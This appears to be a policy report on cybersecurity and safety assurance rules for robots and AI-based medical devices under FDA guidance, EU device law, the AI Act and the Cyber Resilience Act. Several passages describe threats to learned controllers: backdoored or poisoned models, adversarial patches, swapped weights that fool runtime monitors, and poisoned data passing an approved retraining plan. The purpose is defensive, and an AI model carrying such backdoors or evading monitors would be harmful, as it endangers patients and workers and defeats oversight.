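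The FDA's guidance applies to devices that contain AI, but most of its advice is about conventional software. A software bill of materials can correctly name a vision model and its supplier even if somebody planted a backdoor in the model before the robot maker bought it. The FDA points out that cryptographic checks can confirm that data has not changed, but not that it is valid. Such checks would therefore not stop a printed adversarial patch.

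### Two risk assessments

Makers of medical devices manage safety risks under the international standard ISO 14971, which assesses risk by severity and probability. After adding controls, they check how much risk remains and whether the controls have created new risks.

AAMI, the American association that develops many medical device standards, has published two documents on managing security risks. TIR57 describes a security process that is linked in both directions to the safety process. SW96 sets specific requirements for managing these risks over the whole life of a device, within the framework of ISO 14971. The FDA recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety assessment, partly because the two cover different kinds of harm. For example, theft of a company's designs may matter to the security team without putting any patient at risk.

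The two assessments also treat likelihood differently. The FDA thinks the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident cannot be quantified from historical data or modelling, so it asks makers to rate exploitability instead. Testers can check that rating by trying to break in.

Vulnerabilities also usually become easier to exploit over time. The FDA reasons that if a hired tester can exploit a vulnerability before the device goes on sale, attackers will probably be able to exploit it more easily in later years. A maker can either assume the worst-case exploitability and design for it, or justify a lower exploitability rating for the whole life of the device. The FDA says makers should design out any vulnerability listed in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit.

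### One software fault, assessed twice

The FDA's guidance describes a software fault that a clinician might trigger by accident. The fault occurs only occasionally, so the maker judges the risk acceptable in its safety assessment. But an attacker might look for the same fault and cause its effects continuously, which could make the risk unacceptable.

To see how the two assessments would work together, suppose the fault makes a bedside monitor restart. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA gives the example of all the monitors on one network restarting together, with too few staff to watch every patient. Suppose also that a restart takes one minute and happens about once in 1,000 hours, so a patient goes unmonitored for one minute in 60,000.

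| Step | Safety team | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | One patient goes unmonitored for a minute, rarely. Acceptable. | Anyone on the hospital network can cause a restart without logging in. Highly exploitable. |
| Exchange | Learns that every monitor on the ward could restart repeatedly | Learns how quickly an unmonitored patient could come to harm |
| Second assessment | A whole ward goes unmonitored for as long as the attack lasts. Unacceptable. | The monitor must reject the message unless it comes from an authorised source |
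| Check of the remedy | Can a nurse still restart a frozen monitor quickly? | Can the testers still cause a restart from the network? |

Neither team could have reached the right answer alone, because the safety team had no reason to think the fault would occur on every monitor at once, and the security team could not judge how long patients can safely go without monitoring. The last row is necessary because a remedy for one kind of risk can create another, and the FDA asks manufacturers to ensure that it doesn't. If the new protection required the bedside nurse to enter a password, for example, it might cause more harm than the original fault.

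The Raven II's emergency stop is a useful safety control, but it weakened security by giving the attacker a quick way to prevent an operation. A security team reviewing it would probably ask for authenticated commands, so that an outsider could not trigger the stop, but would leave the physical stop button unchanged.

### The unfinished guidance on AI

The FDA published a separate draft guidance on devices that use AI in January 2025. The FDA says the final version will recommend what makers should submit and how they should design and develop such devices. The draft's cybersecurity section describes several threats to AI, including data poisoning, model evasion (misleading inputs), and attempts to steal a model or extract information from it. In the draft, the FDA mostly asks makers to address these threats in the architecture views and tests they already prepare, and does not set a level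 of resistance that a model must reach.

The draft does not appear to be final. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency intends to publish if it has the resources. In October, Taylor (2026) reported on the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so more specific advice on surgical robots may follow. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale. This could matter for surgical robots whose controllers build on language models.

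Until then, the maker of a robot with a learned controller has to work out for itself how the general cybersecurity guidance applies to that controller. It could include the supplier of the training data in its threat model and test the robot with misleading images. The February guidance allows this, but a maker that considered only networks and passwords could prepare every recommended document without addressing the learned controller.

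### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, puts its cybersecurity requirements in Annex I, among the general requirements for safety and performance, rather than in a separate provision like section 524B. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security. They must specify the security measures the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. They must also protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended.

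These requirements are short, so manufacturers rely on MDCG 2019-16, legally non-binding guidance from a group of national authorities. Like the FDA's guidance, it treats security risk management as a process that runs alongside safety risk management and exchanges results with it. It also warns that security can be too strict, since a clinician may need a device urgently and have no time to log in.

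IEC 81001-5-1 is an international standard for building security into health software throughout its life. It covers activities such as threat modelling, secure coding, testing and handling vulnerabilities. The FDA names it as one possible framework and says that it may partly meet the agency's recommendations on testing, so a maker can use much of the same work in both the US and Europe. The standard covers how the maker develops its software, so following it doesn't prove that a particular robot is safe when somebody has compromised its controller.

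The AI Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess, which generally include surgical robots. One of these requirements, Article 15, covers poisoning and misleading inputs, neither of which the Medical Device Regulation mentions. The Digital Omnibus delay also gives makers of these devices until 2 August 2028 to comply. Medical devices appear to remain directly under the AI Act, unlike machinery, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a change similar to the one for machinery, as part of a wider revision of the medical device rules.

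A surgical robot that goes on sale in Europe in 2027 will therefore need a notified body's approval, but its maker will not yet have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements on poisoning. The notified body could still ask about poisoning, since the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to follow the state of the art. How closely it examines the issue will probably depend on how well its assessors understand machine learning.

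### If the model is compromised during treatment

If a learned controller is stitching tissue when a monitor reports that somebody may have altered the model, neither the US nor the EU rules specify whether the robot should stop, hold still or hand control to the surgeon. A fixed rule would be hard to write, because stopping with a needle in the tissue may itself be unsafe.

In its guidance, the FDA says that devices should detect and log suspected compromises, notify users of abnormal behaviour, and protect critical functions even after an attacker has compromised part of the device. Manufacturers should weigh the benefits and risks before letting a security alarm change how a device works. An authorised user should also be able to restore a trusted configuration.

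Restoring a trusted configuration is useful between operations but seldom in the middle of a stitch. It doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model the manufacturer approved.

Handing control to the surgeon is more promising, but the surgeon must be ready and the route from the console to the motors must work. If the commands still pass through a computer that the attacker controls, the robot may not respond to the surgeon, just as the robot at Washington did not respond to the students' console. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for a gradual change, a predictive monitor would gain three to ten readings before the error became large enough to detect, which is roughly 20 to 80 milliseconds. It would gain no time if the change were sudden. No surgeon can react that fast, so an automatic mechanism has to limit the tool's movement before the surgeon takes over.

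The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. A compromised model might count as a single fault if it can only send bad commands to a separate limiter. If the same attacker can also falsify the position readings and switch off the alarm, several protections fail together, and an analysis that considers one fault at a time will miss the combined failure. The FDA's architecture views are better for finding this problem because the maker has to show how the parts of the system connect. A reviewer can then ask which parts would still protect the patient if an attacker controlled the computer that runs the model.

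## Patches and new vulnerabilities after deployment

A safety case that is sound when the packing arm goes into service in March may no longer hold by September, even if nobody touches the arm. The last line of the case assumes that nobody changes the scanner's settings or the speed limit without permission. Whether that remains true depends on what attackers know and what resources they have. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the speed limit's software, anyone on the factory network may be able to raise the limit. If AI agents make such flaws easier to find, an attack that once needed an expert may no longer need one.

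A safety case can include inspection dates for parts that wear out, but nobody can predict when a security flaw will be published. The learned controller can also change after deployment if its supplier replaces the model remotely.

### Freezing a design and patching it

Safety engineers keep their evidence valid by freezing the design. They test one version, record which version it was, and re-examine any change before customers get it, because even a small change can delay a stop signal. Security engineers, however, want to install a fix within days, because a published flaw gets easier to exploit over time.

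If it takes three months to reassess the arm and a software supplier issues a security fix every month, a factory that waits for each reassessment will always lack the last three fixes. If the factory instead installs each fix at once, it will always be running software that no one has fully assessed.

Pacemakers are a well-documented case. In August 2016, an investment firm and a security company publicised flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. Someone within radio range could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed its pacing. A year later, the FDA approved a firmware update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. It is unclear how much of that year the approval took. The FDA says it does not usually need to review changes made solely to strengthen security, but it reviewed this one.

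The update had its own risk. It took about three minutes in a clinic, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. In the maker's earlier updates, 0.161% of devices had gone back to the old firmware and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have left about 750 on the old version and disabled about 14. Nobody knew of an attack on a patient, so doctors had to weigh the small, measured risk of updating against the unknown risk of an attack. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors.

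An update can also disrupt a machine it was not meant to affect. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the plant's control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a loss of cooling water and shut down the reactor, which cost the plant two days of operation. The safety system failed safe, but the people who installed the update had not expected it to affect the reactor.

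A robot maker can avoid much of this conflict through design. If the packing arm's scanner and speed limit run on separate hardware that the host computer cannot change, the maker can patch the host every week without revisiting the argument about injury. Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for much the same purpose. The conflict remains for the safety functions, which need fewer patches but much more testing after each one.

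### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires patching for most connected products. It applies alongside the Machinery Regulation and also covers many robots that the Regulation leaves out.

| Machine | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Packing arm with a network connection | Yes, together with the Machinery Regulation |
| Robot vacuum cleaner or talking toy | Yes |
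| Surgical robot | No, because the Medical Device Regulation applies |
| Car covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules | No |
| Drone certified under the EU's aviation rules | No |
| Robot dog developed exclusively for defence | No |

The Act also excludes marine equipment that has its own EU rules, and spare parts identical to the ones they replace.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act treats a maker's server as part of the product if the maker is responsible for the server's software and the robot would lose a function without it. This fills a gap in the draft machinery standard, which leaves such servers out. But according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 excludes the systems a maker uses to distribute security updates. An attacker who controlled those systems could alter every robot in a fleet. The maker must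 still distribute updates securely and report any intrusion that puts malicious code into them.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker will have to:

- list the product's software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay
- test the product's security regularly
- accept vulnerability reports from outsiders and have a policy for handling them
- publish information about each flaw once a fix is available
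- provide security updates free of charge, unless it has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product

Hypershell told researchers that it was not accepting outside reports about its exoskeleton. It would have to change that policy to sell in the EU.

The maker must do this for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The support period should be longer if people will probably use the product for longer, and according to the Act's introduction, industrial control systems often stay in use well beyond five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. If an arm works for fifteen years but has support for only five, published flaws would accumulate over the other ten, so before buying, a factory should compare the end date with how long it plans to use the arm.

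The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties do not apply to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. An arm sold in February 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption, but the Act will not require its maker to keep patching it. The maker of an identical arm sold a year later will have that duty.

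### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Makers must already report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and cover older products too. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the deadlines. The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

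Reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA. The platform was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A maker that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

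These reports could eventually improve the thin public record of attacks on robots, but probably only a little. Makers do not have to report flaws that researchers find in good faith, and researchers carried out nearly all the known takeovers. Makers also have to report an attack only once they become aware of it, so if an investigator mistakes a hijacked arm for a faulty one, the attack will go unreported.

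The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the national response team can inform users itself if the maker is too slow. For the worker at the packing bench, this warning matters more than the report to the authorities, because the factory can act on it the same day.

### Updates in a factory

The Act partly addresses the safety engineer's worries. Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically, with a way to opt out, but this does not apply to products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. Where technically feasible, makers must also provide security fixes separately from new features, so a factory can fix a vulnerability without changing how its robot moves.

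Separating a security fix from other changes in behaviour is difficult for a learned controller. A programmer who fixes a missing password check can point to the lines that changed, but retraining a model to resist a printed adversarial patch changes parameters throughout the model. The file that contains the fix may therefore also change how a robot arm grips bottles.

A company that sells a controller as separate software may also stop fixing older versions once it releases a substantially modified one, provided that customers can move to the new version free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment. This rule is sensible for office software, but a factory could have to pay for a new safety assessment after a free upgrade to its robot's controller, and it is unclear whether that expense would count as a cost of adapting equipment.

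### When new weights make a new product

After a substantial modification under the Act, the maker has to check the product's conformity again and may need a new assessment. An update is a substantial modification if it changes the intended purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the level of cybersecurity risk. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the intended purpose is not a substantial modification.

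Retraining the packing arm to ignore stickers would therefore probably not be a substantial modification, while retraining it to handle knives probably would. Many updates will fall between these cases, such as one that makes the arm follow spoken instructions from anyone nearby. The arm may still only pack bottles, but an attacker would have a new way to attack it.

According to Orrick, under the guidance makers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This saves a lot of work on ordinary software. When a modification changes a model's weights, the maker first has to show that an aspect is unaffected, and repeating the test may be the only convincing way to do so for anything that depends on the model's behaviour.

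Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. An integrator that retrains a robot arm's model for a different job and sells the result could become responsible for the security of a controller it did not design.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Tim Kelly and John McDermid described a method for maintaining safety cases around 2000, long before most robots had learned controllers. An engineer finds the part of the case that a change challenges, follows its links up to the claims that rely on it, and decides which claims need new support. This is a form of change-impact analysis. On the packing arm, it might give these results:

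| What changes | What the maker has to show again | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the speed limit's software becomes public | That nobody can change the limit without permission | Impact measurements, and tests of the scanner and the limit as built |
| The host computer gets a security fix | That commands arrive on time, and that the host still cannot change the safety settings | The same, plus tests of the controller if its weights and inputs are unchanged |
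| The controller gets new weights, and the scanner and speed limit work without it | How well it packs, and where the weights and training data came from | Impact measurements and tests of the safety functions, while the arm handles the same bottles |
| The controller gets new weights, and the case relies on it to stop for people | Every test of how it detects and avoids people | Very little about how the arm behaves near people |

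In the last row, the maker also loses the arm's operating record, because the arm handled the million bottles with the old weights. After a thousand bottles without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of three in a thousand on the new model's failure rate, compared with three in a million for the old model. The maker can replay recorded camera images to see where the two models disagree. This finds changes in behaviour quickly, but only in normal work.

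The method works only if somebody has written down the links and somebody notices when a change occurs. If a supplier replaces a model without announcing it, the case can become wrong without anyone reviewing it.

### Safety cases that change during use

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers identify the assumptions that leave the most doubt, monitor them while the system is in use, analyse what the data mean for the claims, and respond by changing the system or the case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses a related idea, the safety performance indicator, which is a measurement tied to a particular claim and given a limit. If the packing arm's case assumes that people come within reach no more than 50 times a shift, the arm can count how often they do. A count of 200 would show that the assumption is false,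 even if nobody has been hurt.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies runtime safety assurance to a car that parks itself. The car relies on a learned object detector to avoid hitting pedestrians while it is moving. A hazard analysis and a fault tree identify the relevant conditions, such as fog, rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. While the car is driving, the network uses current measurements to estimate how well the detector should be working and how uncertain that estimate is.

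Simulated drives were also used to learn rules for where the limits of safe operation lie, but the published rules need checking because two of them can conflict. In certain combinations of light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the limits, while another puts the same car inside them if the rain is light enough. If a team let such rules update its safety case automatically, they could make the case contradict itself.

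A monitor like this also protects poorly against attackers. The conditions in the parking example describe only the car's speed and surroundings. If somebody replaced the detector's weights on a clear day, every measurement would look good and the calculated confidence would stay high. A robot maker could add security conditions, such as whether the weights match their approved fingerprint and whether any component has a published flaw without a fix. The monitor would then have to run where the attacker could not reach it.

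Keeping a large case up to date is also a lot of work. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from Warwick University and the self-driving company Wayve, say that manual maintenance is slow and prone to inconsistencies when a system changes quickly. They criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development. Their framework adds a post-release phase and covers each phase under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. They record the claims in spreadsheets, from which software can draw the diagrams, so nobody has to redraw them by hand after each change.

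The framework's worked example is a self-driving vehicle whose AI handles the whole driving task. The parking study is also a worked example. Neither is a trial in which researchers gave a fleet real patches and counted how often the updated case was right. A robot maker would need evidence from such a trial before letting software decide that a claim still holds.

### Approving changes in advance

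The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA first completed its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the modifications, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a modification that follows it without another application.

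For a surgical robot, a plan might let the maker use images from more hospitals to retrain the model that recognises instruments. The maker would commit in advance to the data source, the retraining procedure, the tests and the scores the new model must reach. If the model missed a score, the maker could not release it under the plan. A change that let the robot stitch tissue by itself would need a new application.

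An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in 2020. This shows that a regulator will accept the approach, but it is weak evidence for robots, because a person holds the ultrasound probe and can ignore bad advice.

These plans suit routine retraining better than emergencies, because the maker has to describe each modification beforehand and cannot describe a defence against an attack that does not exist yet. A plan also gives attackers a reason to target the training data. Poisoned data could pass through an authorised procedure and produce a backdoored model that reaches every required score. The plan should therefore include checks on where the data came from and adversarial tests that the maker updates as new attacks appear.

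The Cyber Resilience Act has a weak equivalent. A change of purpose counts as substantial only if the maker did not foresee it, so a maker can list planned changes in the first risk assessment. But for most products no authority approves that list, and a listed change still counts as substantial if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the risk.

### Running the fleet in the meantime

Suppose a flaw in the packing arm becomes public on a Friday and the fix will take three weeks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that has reason to believe its product breaks the security requirements must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A national authority can order measures even for a product that meets every requirement, if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people. Neither rule is likely to settle whether and how workers use the arm on Monday.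 The factory usually has to decide that, because as the employer it must keep its workers safe, but it often knows less about the flaw than anyone else involved.

The maker can help by deciding in advance how the factory should respond to each kind of flaw. If a flaw affects only the host computer, and that computer can't change the scanner or speed limit, the factory can disconnect the arm from the network and keep packing. If the flaw lets someone raise the speed limit, the factory should stop the arm or put a fence around it until the fix arrives. A dynamic safety case could trigger these responses automatically, but the person who sets its limits still makes the decision in advance.

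A predetermined change control plan helps the maker introduce a new model but does not cover whether the old one may stay in use while the maker tests its replacement. For a surgical robot, the hospital and the maker have to compare the risk of an attack with the harm from cancelled operations. When pacemakers were found to have a security vulnerability, the FDA advised against removing them, which would have meant surgery for hundreds of thousands of people.
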